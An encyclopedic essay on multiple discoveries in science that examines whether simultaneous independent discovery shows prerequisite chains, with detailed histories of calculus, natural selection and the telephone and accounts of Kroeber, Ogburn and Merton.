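# Simultaneous independent discovery as evidence of prerequisite chains in science

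## What a multiple discovery is and what is inferred from it

A multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018) writes in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* that in 1879 Thomas Edison patented an incandescent lamp in the United States and Joseph Swan, an English physicist and chemist, patented his own in Britain. Their designs were so similar that the two men went into business together as the Edison & Swan United Electric Light Company, or Ediswan. One might infer that if neither man had been born, someone else would have invented the electric lamp at about the same time.

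Calculus, natural selection and the telephone are the most common examples of multiple discovery, and many people have generalized from them about how science works. They believe that a breakthrough becomes possible once certain earlier results exist, that somebody then makes it fairly soon, and that it matters little who. Some also conclude that discoveries have to come in order, so adding researchers can speed up science only so much.

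### Multiples, singletons and rediscovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, introduced the term "multiple" for a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. A "singleton" is a discovery or invention that only one person or team makes.

The word "independently" excludes a good deal. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a method for finding multiples by computer: it places papers on a kind of map of the literature and flags pairs that lie unusually close together. The researchers checked 80 flagged papers and counted 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, though, the same authors had simply spread a finding over several publications. The other 34 acknowledged a counterpart by somebody else, and only those are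 multiples in Merton's sense. (Since the method had picked out all 80 beforehand, 34 in 80 is no guide to how common multiples are.)

Merton's term covers both simultaneous discovery and rediscovery. In a simultaneous discovery, people working at roughly the same time find the same thing without having heard of each other's results. In a rediscovery, someone independently finds what another person found years or centuries before. Around 300 AD, the Greek geometer Pappus had a rule that the volume of a solid made by rotating a flat figure about an axis equals the figure's area times the distance its centre of mass travels. Paul Guldin and other scholars reached the same rule in the early seventeenth century, independently according to the account cited in Robin Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

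Simultaneous discovery and rediscovery centuries later are different kinds of evidence. When two people find the same thing in the same decade, this suggests that something had recently changed to make the discovery possible. The volume rule doesn't suggest such a change, because Pappus had whatever it required some thirteen centuries before Guldin.

Rediscovery is also hard to observe. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that once a result is published, most people who could have found it themselves hear about it and work on something else. They have good reason to check for existing work, because a patent protects only one inventor and most academic credit goes to the first discoverer. Multiples therefore tend to fall within the communication lag, the time between a discovery and other researchers' learning of it. For example, the US patent office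 generally keeps an application secret for at least its first 18 months, during which someone else can invent the same device without knowing about the application.

So rediscovery happens mainly when scientists haven't heard of the earlier result. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, repeats his example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, who left many results that nobody knew about and that other scientists rediscovered. Merton noted that even a published finding often goes unnoticed until somebody uncovers or rediscovers it, and only then becomes part of the science.

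When only one person is credited with a discovery, it may be that nobody else was close, or that others were a month behind and gave up when they read the paper. A list of names and dates cannot settle which is true of a given singleton. Merton thought that all discoveries were in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. In a 2024 post, *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, John Wentworth instead looked for "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was anywhere near making.

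### Prerequisites and chains

A prerequisite is an earlier result, tool or body of data without which nobody could have made a discovery. Newton's theory of the moon's motion, for example, needed the mechanics of his *Principia*, and the accuracy of the available astronomical measurements limited how good the theory could be. People in seventeenth-century England badly wanted a way to find longitude at sea, which a good theory of the moon could provide, but according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, social urgency alone did not solve the problem.

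Prerequisites usually have prerequisites of their own. A prerequisite chain is a series of discoveries in which each one requires the one before it. For example, the theory of the moon's motion required Newton's *Principia*, and the tables that navigators could use to find their longitude required that theory.

Serial depth is the number of steps in a body of work that must be done one after another, however many people are available. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares it to building a skyscraper, where the builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next. Depth differs from size. If ten results all depend on one starting point and not on each other, the serial depth is two, because ten teams can produce them at the same time once the starting point exists. If the same ten results form a chain, each depending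 on the one before, the depth is ten, and nine of the teams will spend most of their time waiting.

In 2014, Ord wrote about how to schedule work on threats to humanity's survival. He counted serial depth as a reason to begin some research early, but he was less certain of it than of his other considerations, and the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

### The argument in five steps

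Merton put the core of the usual inference into one sentence: discoveries "become virtually inevitable" once the prerequisite knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Written out, and carried through to the conclusion about the size of the workforce, the argument goes like this:

1. Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time.
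2. The best explanation is that the prerequisites of the discovery had just become available.
3. So discoveries wait on their prerequisites, and arrive soon after them.
4. So science advances along prerequisite chains.
5. So extra researchers mainly speed up the last step, from the prerequisites already in hand to the discovery they permit.

Each step is a bigger claim than the one before, and a person can accept any of them and balk at the next.

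Step 1 is a claim about frequency, and the only one of the five steps that counting alone could settle. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 multiples in 1922, and others have added many more. Clancy objects that such lists show that multiples are possible but not that they are common, because nobody compiling them also counts the discoveries that happened once. The famous cases may also mislead because more people pursue an idea that looks important in advance.

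Step 2 adds a cause. On this reading, Newton and Leibniz both came to calculus because earlier mathematics had brought it one move away. The "adjacent possible" is theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for whatever is one move away from what already exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) applies the term to simultaneous discovery, which it treats as evidence that the available next moves lead very different minds to the same discovery.

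Discoveries can also share a date for other reasons. Merton's own sentence includes one, attention. If a new need draws many people to a problem in the same year, several may solve it together even if its prerequisites had been available for fifty years. Some coincidences fit neither account well. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland each found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier, whom Whitty quotes, regard this as a genuine and striking case of independent discovery, because the find was too specific to be the inevitable result of any general trend in the science.

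People have still relied heavily on step 2. When Simonton was a first-year graduate student at Harvard, a sociology professor advised him that creative genius was not a proper subject for psychologists, because multiples showed that a social and cultural system produces creativity. Simonton disagreed then and still does. He thinks multiples cannot be evidence for that kind of determinism at all.

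There are three main rival explanations of why multiples happen.

According to the inevitability view, someone is bound to make a discovery soon after its prerequisites exist and enough people are working on the problem. On this view, Edison and Swan invented the incandescent lamp at about the same time because it had become possible to make one, and a third inventor would have invented it if both had died young.

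On the chance view, multiples are coincidences we should expect when many people make many uncertain attempts. A few problems will have two or three successes and most will have one or none, so explaining the multiples doesn't require supposing that anything had just changed.

On the contingency view, what people discover and when depends heavily on particular people and choices. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* asks what Darwin and Wallace would have discovered without the lucky opportunities their travels gave them, and warns that hindsight makes chance events look inevitable.

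Step 3 extends the claim from multiples to all discoveries, including singletons. It also conflates necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for a discovery if nobody can make the discovery without it, and sufficient if somebody will make the discovery once it holds. Prerequisites are necessary by definition, so "discoveries wait on their prerequisites" is true but uninformative if it means only that. The more interesting claim is that once the prerequisites exist, an ordinary amount of attention is enough for somebody to make the discovery quickly. This claim would make the individual discoverer replaceable, but a multiple is much weaker evidence for it than it looks.

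Merton granted that the inevitability holds only under conditions that were "still poorly identified", because the record includes the scientists who made a discovery and usually omits those who worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose two hundred people attempt a problem, and each has one chance in a hundred of solving it. On average two will succeed, and historians will record a multiple. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If only ten people try, the probability drops to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10 per cent, even though the prerequisites are the same. Now suppose only two people ever tried and both were almost certain to succeed. A historian who knows only who succeeded could not tell this case from the one in which two hundred people tried.

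Step 4 is about the shape of science as a whole, and step 3 could be entirely right without establishing it. Discoveries might have many prerequisites but little serial depth. A machine that combines twenty components, developed at the same time in twenty workshops, depends on all of them but has a serial depth of only two. There may also be several routes to the same discovery, and Nautilus observes that nobody knows how many. If mathematicians could have reached calculus without some result Newton relied on, that result was never a prerequisite. Multiples can even count against a chain, because when co-discoverers took different paths, anything that only one of them used was evidently not necessary. Simultaneous discovery is evidence about the final stage before a discovery. Separate historical work is needed to establish how many stages came before it and whether they had to come in that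 order.

Step 5 adds time and the number of researchers to the argument. The time each link in a chain takes has two parts. Search time is the wait between a discovery becoming possible and someone making it, and more researchers can shorten it. Irreducible time is the part they cannot shorten. Step 5 requires irreducible time to be a large share of the total, which steps 1 to 4 do not establish. If the links of a long chain consist mostly of search time, doubling the number of researchers might nearly halve the time for every link, and so for the whole chain, even though the discoveries would still have to happen in sequence.

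Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, care about step 5. If the step holds for their field, a rush of new researchers shortly before such systems arrive could not make up for the lost years. Merton's practical advice favoured putting more people on a problem. He warned funders who wanted to stamp out "wasteful duplication" that if they let only one or two teams work on a hard problem, nobody might solve it.

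## Three cases in detail: calculus, natural selection and the telephone

How much we can learn about prerequisites from a multiple depends on how long the last prerequisite had been available, so the dates matter. Publication dates can be misleading because Newton and Darwin both waited decades to publish their discoveries. Letters, notebooks and patent papers are a better guide.

### Calculus

In the early seventeenth century, mathematicians could solve two problems about curves only in particular cases. One was finding the tangent, the straight line that just touches a curve at a given point and shows how steep it is there. The other was finding the area under the curve. Calculus is a set of general rules for solving both, and it relies on the fact that finding areas and finding tangents are inverse operations, like multiplication and division.

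Most of the pieces of calculus existed by 1660. In 1635 Bonaventura Cavalieri published a method that treated a flat figure as a stack of infinitely many parallel lines, and he used it to find areas under simple curves such as y = x². By the late 1630s Pierre de Fermat's method for finding tangents was circulating. He compared a curve at two points a tiny distance apart and then set that distance to zero. René Descartes's geometry of 1637 let mathematicians describe a curve by an equation. John Wallis extended the area results to fractional powers of x in *Arithmetica Infinitorum* (1656). In 1670 Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor in the mathematics chair at Cambridge, published a geometrical proof that the tangent and area problems are inverses.

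Newton worked out a general method in 1665–66 and wrote it up in a tract of October 1666, so he can't have needed Barrow's book, though he was at Cambridge while Barrow was lecturing and may have heard some of it. But he did use Wallis's *Arithmetica Infinitorum*, which he worked through in the winter of 1664–65 and which led him to the binomial series. This series turns an expression such as √(1 − x²) into an infinite sum of simple powers, whose areas he could find one at a time. Newton's method came about nine years after Wallis's book.

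Leibniz started from sequences of numbers. In the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the differences between neighbours are 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15, the last square minus the first. Summing undoes differencing, and Leibniz came to see that the same should hold for a curve if the steps were infinitely small.

Leibniz knew little of the recent literature when he began. On a visit to London in early 1673 he described one of his schemes for handling differences, and the mathematician John Pell told him that it was well known in England and that Gabriel Mouton had published it in 1670. That April Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, wrote to tell him that Pietro Mengoli had found it too. Knobloch, in *Originalität, Priorität und Reputation*, calls this a somewhat embarrassing experience. After returning to Paris, Leibniz spent 1673 learning mathematics properly, according to a timeline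 at WIAS, a mathematics institute in Berlin. His notes from October and November 1675 contain the signs d and ∫ that students still use. By autumn 1676, according to *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, he had the rule d(xⁿ) = nxⁿ⁻¹dx for whole-number n.

Newton and Leibniz took different routes to calculus, so it is hard to tell what the last prerequisite was. Newton depended on Wallis's series, but someone who started from sums and differences might have managed without them. In that case the last prerequisite was Descartes's way of writing curves as equations, and mathematicians could have invented calculus nearly thirty years before Newton did.

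Leibniz had several chances to learn from Newton before he published anything on calculus. Newton listed them in a draft that The Newton Project has transcribed. In 1669 Barrow passed one of Newton's papers to John Collins, who corresponded with many mathematicians from London. Oldenburg sent Leibniz eight series in April 1675. In 1676 Leibniz received a copy of a 1672 letter in which Newton gave an example of drawing tangents. Newton also wrote two letters for him that year, dated 13 June and 24 October. Newton was arguing his side of a bitter quarrel in the draft, and he emphasized these letters as much as he could.

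The order of events favours Leibniz, though. The eight series were results without the general method behind them, and Newton's letters came the year after Leibniz's notes with d and ∫. In the October letter Newton hid the central statement of his method in an anagram, which was useless to anyone who didn't already know the answer. That same autumn Collins showed Leibniz the 1669 paper, *De analysi*, without Newton's knowledge. Leibniz took thirteen pages of notes on series and none on calculus, as one would expect if he already had his own. When he replied to Newton in 1677, he explained his calculus openly.

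Leibniz published his calculus in 1684. Newton didn't publish a full explanation of his method until 1704, when their supporters were already fighting over priority. The Royal Society, with Newton as its president, ruled in his favour and distributed free copies of its case across Europe. That document, which Sonar summarises, emphasises how freely Collins had shared Newton's results with able mathematicians. Historians now generally accept that Newton and Leibniz worked independently.

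On a simple example, Newton's and Leibniz's calculations match almost line by line. Newton thought of x and y as quantities flowing in time and called their speeds fluxions, which he later wrote ẋ and ẏ. For the curve y = x², in a tiny moment o, x grows by ẋo and y by ẏo, so y + ẏo = (x + ẋo)². Subtracting y = x², dividing by o and dropping the term that still contains o gives ẏ = 2xẋ, so the slope ẏ/ẋ is 2x. Leibniz, without using time, let x grow by an infinitely small difference dx, so that y grows by dy = 2x dx + (dx)². He discarded (dx)² as negligible and got dy/dx = 2x.

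Newton and Leibniz differed more in their concepts than in their answers. Newton thought in terms of motion and relied heavily on infinite series, while Leibniz wanted a notation that would let others apply the rules almost mechanically. Whitty quotes the reviewer Brian Blank, who finds multiples more noteworthy when research paths that began in different directions cross, and suggests Newton and Leibniz as an example.

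### Natural selection

The theory of natural selection has few premises. Members of a species vary, their offspring tend to inherit the variations, and parents produce more offspring than can survive. Individuals with useful variations survive and breed more often than the rest, so over many generations the species changes.

Darwin took the premise about overproduction from Thomas Malthus, whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that population tends to outrun food. Historians used to argue over when Darwin read the essay and how much it mattered to him. Herbert's *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* explains that lost pages from his notebooks, published in 1967, settled the date. He was reading Malthus on 28 September 1838 and saw at once that the essay bore on his ideas about the origin of species. Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he had picked the book up "for amusement"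 and was "well prepared" for it by long observation of animals and plants (reproduced in Carr, *Malthus On Population*, 2017).

The book that completed Darwin's theory was forty years old when he read it. Many educated people had already read it without thinking of natural selection. Most of them lacked Darwin's preparation, which included five years of collecting on the *Beagle* and a close reading of Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–33). Lyell argued that ordinary causes had shaped the Earth slowly over immense periods, and a theory of slow change in species requires that much time.

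Alfred Russel Wallace, who collected specimens for a living, had read much the same books as Darwin. The University of Otago lists Lyell, Malthus, Alexander von Humboldt's travels, Robert Chambers's *Vestiges* (a popular book in favour of evolution) and Darwin's journal of his voyage. Like Darwin, Wallace had spent years in the tropics, first in the Amazon and then in the Malay Archipelago. In 1855 he published a paper arguing that every new species appears close in place and time to a similar one. This was evidence for descent, but it didn't provide a mechanism. He thought of the mechanism in February 1858, during a bout of fever, when he remembered Malthus's book, which he had read more than a decade earlier.

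Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, described natural selection before either Darwin or Wallace. He set it out in 1831 in a book on growing timber for warships, mostly in the appendix, where almost nobody interested in species would look. He claimed priority in a gardening magazine in 1860, after the *Origin of Species* appeared. Darwin replied that he had not known of the passage but that Matthew had anticipated him by many years. Only the first volume of Lyell's *Principles* was out by the time Matthew's book went to press, or shortly before, so a person could evidently reach the basic idea without the later volumes. Matthew offered little evidence for the idea and did not follow it up.

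Wallace could discover natural selection independently only because Darwin had left the theory unpublished for twenty years. Darwin wrote a sketch of it in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844, then put them away. In a biology textbook, Phelan calls the delay inexplicable and hints that Darwin feared the reaction, though Darwin was also busy with other work, including eight years on barnacles. Lyell warned him that someone else might publish first. Had Darwin published in 1844, Wallace would almost certainly have read him, and natural selection would now look like a singleton with an obscure forerunner.

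Wallace and Darwin were already in touch. Lyell had recommended Wallace's 1855 paper to Darwin, who told Wallace so in a letter of 22 December 1857. Wallace knew that Darwin was working on species but did not know his mechanism. He sent his essay to Darwin from the island of Ternate and asked him to forward it to Lyell. Some writers have suspected Darwin of taking material from it before passing it on. Smith (2015), in *Did Wallace's Ternate essay and letter on natural selection come as a reply ...?*, notes that there is no solid evidence for this, and concludes that Wallace very likely wasn't replying to the December letter. Darwin's notebooks and his sketch of 1842 predate the essay by many years.

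In a letter reproduced in an Australian National University text, Darwin told Lyell that he had never seen "a more striking coincidence" and that Wallace could not have summarised Darwin's 1842 sketch better if he had had it in front of him. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society to hear papers by both men on 1 July 1858, and Indiana University Libraries gives 20 August as the date of printing. The introduction, reproduced in CDU eBooks' *Darwin and Wallace papers*, presents them as having conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another". This fairly describes how they arrived at the theory, but the two men did know each other, as they had been exchanging letters.

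Darwin was upset when he wrote his remark about the coincidence, on the day he received the essay, and the papers are somewhat less alike than the remark suggests. Darwin built his case on an analogy with breeders, who change pigeons and cattle by choosing which ones to mate. Wallace argued that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones, because farmers protect them from the struggle for existence. Still, both men described the same mechanism and used it to explain how varieties turn into new species.

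### The telephone

A telephone has to turn the vibrations of the voice into an electric current that varies in the same way, and then turn the current back into sound. By the 1870s, the physics behind this had been known for decades. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry had independently discovered in 1831 that moving a wire through a magnetic field induces a current in it. Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* identifies induction as the principle that made the first commercial telephones work.

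The idea of sending speech by wire was also decades old. Charles Bourseul proposed in Paris in 1854 that a disk vibrating with the voice could open and close a circuit, making a second, distant disk vibrate. Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, built such a device in 1861 and later put it on sale. But a current that only switches on and off can carry the pitch of a note without the finer shape of the wave, which distinguishes one vowel from another. Reis's device could therefore transmit a tune but could not reliably transmit a sentence. Bell's central idea was to keep the circuit closed and make the current rise and fall with the sound.

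In 1888 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Reis had failed because he used the wrong principle, and that nobody had got any further with his method in nearly fifteen years. The judges had to decide whether Reis's work made Bell's patent invalid, which gave them a reason to look for a sharp difference between the two men. The legal historian Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, describes a smaller difference. Weighting one part of Reis's device or stretching its diaphragm tighter was enough to make it work with a continuous current, and with very careful handling it could then transmit speech. If so, a small adjustment could have turned Reis's device into a crude telephone at any time since the early 1860s.

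Improving the telegraph became more lucrative in the 1870s. Until 1872 an American telegraph wire carried one message at a time, and companies could add capacity only by stringing more wire. That year Western Union, the dominant company, adopted a system by Joseph Stearns that sent two messages at once, one each way. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) describes how anyone who could send many messages down one wire stood to become rich. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, read about Stearns in a newspaper and started work on the problem late in 1872. Elisha Gray, a professional inventor whose firm supplied Western Union, began in early 1874, after he noticed his nephew giving himself electric shocks from a bathtub that hummed at the same pitch as the electrical apparatus.

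Bell and Gray both planned to send several telegraph messages over one wire by giving each message its own musical tone. A wire that carries several tones at once is close to being able to carry a voice. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) counts shared demand, in this case for sending more messages over each wire, among the common causes of simultaneous invention.

The two men also knew of each other's work. Bell learned of Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own, and by 1875 each suspected the other of spying. Gray had the better workshop, and on 1 January 1875 an accidental result convinced him that a simple device could transmit speech. He put the idea aside because he saw no profit in it. In October he wrote to his lawyer that Bell was spending all his energy on a "talking telegraph" with no commercial value. Bell, who knew a great deal about the human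 voice but little about the telegraph business, thought that transmitting speech would be a major achievement. On 2 June 1875 he heard the overtones of a plucked reed over the wire and realised that a current could carry a sound as complicated as speech. A month later he and his assistant, Thomas Watson, transmitted vocal sounds, though not words.

Soon after writing that October letter, Gray saw two boys playing with tin cans joined by a string, and worked out an electrical version. A diaphragm would move a rod up and down in a poorly conducting liquid, changing the resistance so that the current varied with the voice. The variable resistance was hardly new, since his old firm had sold liquid rheostats, which also adjusted a current with a rod in liquid. He did nothing about the patent until February.

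Bell's application and Gray's caveat reached the US Patent Office within hours of each other on 14 February 1876, with Bell's arriving first. A caveat was a notice that an inventor had a concept and meant to develop it. *Gray Caveat* claimed "the art of transmitting vocal sounds or conversations telegraphically". Gray could still have contested the patent by filing a full application at once, but his lawyer and his backer advised against it. Bell got the patent on 7 March and transmitted an intelligible sentence on 10 March.

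The fact that Bell and Gray filed on the same day matters less than it seems to. Bell had signed his application on 20 January, and Gray was in Washington on other business when he added a telephone caveat to his filings. If either man's paperwork had moved faster, the filings would have been weeks apart, but the telephone would still count as a simultaneous independent invention.

The dispute over what Bell knew concerns the liquid transmitter. Bell's application mostly describes a device that works by induction, but one passage mentions varying the circuit's resistance by moving a wire in mercury or another liquid. Opponents of the patent accused his lawyers of learning about Gray's caveat from the Patent Office and then secretly adding the passage. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the examiner, Zenas Wilber, was heavily in debt to one of Bell's lawyers and swore in 1886 that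 he had shown Bell the caveat for money.

But Wilber had earlier sworn that everything was routine. According to American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal the Telephone Patent?*, co-written by a biographer of Bell, Wilber was a penniless alcoholic by the time he confessed, and lawyers for a rival company helped him write the confession. The Supreme Court rejected the fraud charge, partly because Bell had discussed varying the resistance in a letter of 4 May 1875. Opposing counsel had argued, as printed in the Court's *Telephone Cases*, that Bell's idea in May 1875 went no further than vibrating a stretched rod or wire, which hadn't worked.

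More recently, the physicist Benjamin Brown found a letter that Bell's fiancée wrote on 17 January 1876. He thinks it confirms that Bell added the liquid transmitter thirty days before Gray thought of his. Marquette University's *Marquette professor settles 144-year controversy on invention of the telephone* (2020) presented this as settling the dispute. The letter is good evidence that Bell didn't take the passage from Gray's caveat, which was filed four weeks later. But it doesn't show that Bell had the idea first, because Hounshell dates Gray's design to the previous autumn.

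Bell's work after filing is harder to defend as independent. He went to Washington in late February, and according to The Telephone Museum's *On this day in Telephone History February 29TH 1876*, Wilber told him that Gray's caveat showed a liquid transmitter. Bell went home, sketched one on 9 March and spoke through it the next day. Learning of Gray's design may have prompted him to try one then. But he had been building induction telephones since June 1875 and soon went back to them, and the telephones his company sold in 1877 were of that kind. The telephone is therefore still a multiple, even if he borrowed the liquid transmitter.

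Bell and Gray used the same principle, a continuous current shaped like the sound wave, but by 14 February neither had sent a word with it. In Gray's liquid transmitter, the current depended on the distance between the rod and an electrode at the bottom of the vessel, while in Bell's it depended on how much of the needle was wet. Tests at the Smithsonian in the 1960s suggested that neither transmitter was good enough for practical use.

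Many other people have claimed to have invented the telephone, and anyone who counts multiples from old lists should be careful with these claims. One company that Bell's firm sued named fifteen people who had supposedly invented it before him. Beauchamp explains that US law gave a patent only to the first inventor, so a rival could escape Bell's monopoly by finding an earlier inventor, and investors paid to look. The best-financed candidate was Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic. The Supreme Court disbelieved him, largely because he had visited the 1876 exhibition where Bell's telephone caused a sensation but had not brought his own instruments or mentioned them to anyone there.

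### How long the prerequisites waited

The discoverers in each case relied on earlier work that they could hardly have done without. For example, nobody could have built Gray's device or Bell's before the electromagnet. But the list of strict prerequisites tends to shrink on inspection, which lengthens the gap between the last prerequisite and the discovery. If Wallis was dispensable, the gap for calculus was nearly thirty years instead of nine. If natural selection required only Malthus and what any breeder or naturalist knew about variation, the gap was thirty-three years for Matthew and forty for Darwin. An instrument maker of the 1830s could have supplied anything in Reis's device that an induction telephone required.

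Suppose that once the prerequisites exist, somebody has the same chance of making the discovery every year, and that nobody hears of earlier successes. Then the average time between the first and second discoveries equals the average wait for the first. Calculus fits this well, with about nine years from Wallis to Newton and nine or ten more to Leibniz. The intervals for natural selection, starting from Malthus, are thirty-three, seven and twenty years, which show no sign of a sudden rush either.

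The telephone doesn't fit a steady rate of discovery. About fourteen years passed between Reis's device and Bell's insight of June 1875, and Gray had his design within another six months. At a steady rate of one discovery every fourteen years, the chance of a second within six months is 1 − e^(−0.5/14), or about 3.5 per cent. The telephone is a famous example partly because the coincidence was so close, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the rate had changed. But there is separate evidence that it had jumped. From 1872, an inventor could make a fortune by sending several tones down one wire, and both Bell and Gray were trying to do so.

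That fortune drew effort to a problem that people could have solved earlier, so it was not a prerequisite. This suggests that much of the telephone's fourteen-year wait was search time. Search time probably also accounts for a good part of the other two waits, although Darwin's and Wallace's years of collecting show that a person can need long preparation before being able to use an old book.

| | Calculus | Natural selection | Telephone |
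|---|---|---|---|
| Main prerequisites | Cavalieri (1635), Fermat (1630s), Descartes (1637), Wallis (1656) | Malthus (1798), Lyell (1830–33), observations of variation | Induction (1831), Reis's device (1861), telegraph research |
| Last prerequisite available | 1656, or 1637 without Wallis | 1833, or 1798 without Lyell | 1861, or 1831 without Reis |
| First of the pair | Newton, 1665–66 | Darwin, September 1838 (Matthew in print, 1831) | Bell, June 1875 |
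| Second of the pair | Leibniz, autumn 1675 | Wallace, February 1858 | Gray, autumn 1875 |
| Wait for the first of the pair | About 9 years, or nearly 30 | About 5 years, or 40 | About 14 years, or 44 |
| Gap between the pair | About 10 years | Over 19 years | Under 6 months; filings on the same day |
| Contact before the second discovery | Series by letter; no general method | Letters, and Wallace had read Darwin's journal; no mechanism | Each knew of the other's telegraph work |
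| How far they found the same thing | Same rules; different concepts and notation | Same mechanism; different use of domestic breeding | Same principle; different transmitters |

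## The view that discoveries become inevitable once their prerequisites exist

Calculus, natural selection and the telephone all seem to have arrived years after they became possible, which is a problem for the inevitability view. But the scholars who developed the view had much longer lists of cases, and an argument for why a society never runs short of people able to make the next discovery.

### Kroeber on talent and timing

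In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Kroeber (1917) argued against writers who explained national achievements by heredity. He accepted that people differ in inborn ability and that discoverers have more than most, but he thought any large group contains about the same proportion of able people. Athens achieved far more around 450 BC than around 550 BC, and the inherited abilities of the Athenians can't have changed much in a century. The difference must lie in the culture that able people grew up in. Kroeber wrote that a hundred Aristotles among our cave-dwelling ancestors would have done less for science than "a dozen plodding mediocrities in the twentieth century".

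If talent is always available and existing knowledge determines what it can achieve, it matters little who the discoverer is. Kroeber thought that if Darwin had lived fifty years later, Wallace would have beaten him to natural selection. If Darwin had lived fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea, dismissed it, or published it to no effect. Kroeber was also sure that if both men had died before publishing, others would have done their work almost at once. He reasoned that because Wallace was so close behind Darwin, more people must have been close behind Wallace. This inference is weak, because a second discoverer makes a third more likely but doesn't establish that there was one.

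Kroeber's favourite case was Gregor Mendel, who worked out basic rules of heredity by breeding peas. Mendel presented his results in 1865, but biologists ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak each reported the same rules within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber concluded that Mendelian heredity dates from 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". But Mendel had discovered it 35 years earlier, so whatever the discovery required must have existed by 1865. Kroeber's evidence better supports the claim that biologists could not use Mendel's rules until they knew more about heredity. If a discovery counts only once other scientists are ready for it, the claim that discoveries come when the world is ready is true by definition.

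Kroeber admitted that talent might be specialised. He thought Beethoven would probably not have worked out calculus if he had grown up in Newton's place. Kroeber treated this as a side issue, but it affects his argument about supply, because a large population will always contain able people but may contain very few with the particular abilities and training that a problem requires.

The linguist Edward Sapir replied the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* that Kroeber had gone too far in removing the individual from history altogether. He observed that Kroeber had shrewdly taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where it is relatively easy to argue that individuals don't matter. Sapir's objection does little to weaken the inevitability view of science, since he agreed that the growth of knowledge has "a certain general inevitability".

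### Ogburn and Thomas's list

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas published 148 cases they had collected from histories of science and technology. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of the "great questions" Ogburn set himself early in life was whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces.

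Ogburn's answer was that an invention needs both mental ability and an existing culture that supplies the parts. Ability follows a bell curve, so every large population has some very able people, and the curve barely changes over a few centuries. The stock of tools and ideas, however, keeps growing. Ogburn therefore considered "necessity is the mother of invention" only half true. People in earlier times needed to stop babies from dying at least as urgently as modern people do, but they didn't know how. Once a society has boats and steam engines, though, someone will very probably build a steamboat. A 1924 essay on his theory, *Social Change*, describes the existing culture as the "mother of invention" and the achievement of a genius as the inevitable product of the thought of the age.

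The list only partly fits the theory. In about a third of the entries, at least two claimants are listed under the same year. Four people saw sunspots in 1611, soon after the invention of the telescope, as the inevitability view would lead one to expect. But in about thirty entries, the first two claimants are ten or more years apart. One entry pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked out the same principle of hydrostatics some eighteen centuries later. The listed dates can also make a gap look too short. Ogburn and Thomas date both Darwin's and Wallace's discoveries to 1858, although Darwin had thought of natural selection in 1838.

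Ogburn recognised that the wheel was a difficult case, because he believed people had invented it only once, although many societies had logs to roll and several had animals to pull loads. He replied that a fuller account of the conditions, including cutting tools, metals, terrain and demand, would show what the other societies lacked, and that we say "chance" when we don't know the conditions. He may have been right, but the same reply could be given for every invention that failed to appear when expected, so it can't be evidence that the other societies lacked something necessary.

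### Merton's argument about singletons

By 1961 Merton had found more than 260 multiples, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). He enjoyed pointing out that the theory was itself a multiple. Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had noticed repeated discovery and drawn much the same conclusion, often without knowing of their predecessors.

Merton's main contribution was to argue that singletons need explaining, whereas most people treat them as normal and multiples as curious coincidences. In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He reasoned that publication stops other people from finishing the same work, so historians record one discoverer where there would soon have been two. Ogburn had already made the similar point that a list of inventions made only once would mean little,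 because nobody has any reason to reinvent a widely known device.

Merton cited scientists' behaviour as evidence that such forestalling is common. They keep early results secret, rush into print and fight over who was first. He noted that when leading American scientists described what drove them, they mentioned rivalry more often than anything except curiosity. He also observed that when a biography says a scientist cared nothing for priority, it usually describes a priority dispute a few pages later. For example, one book quotes Harvey Cushing's remark that his fellow surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers the argument from scientists' concern for priority one of Merton's more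 plausible ones.

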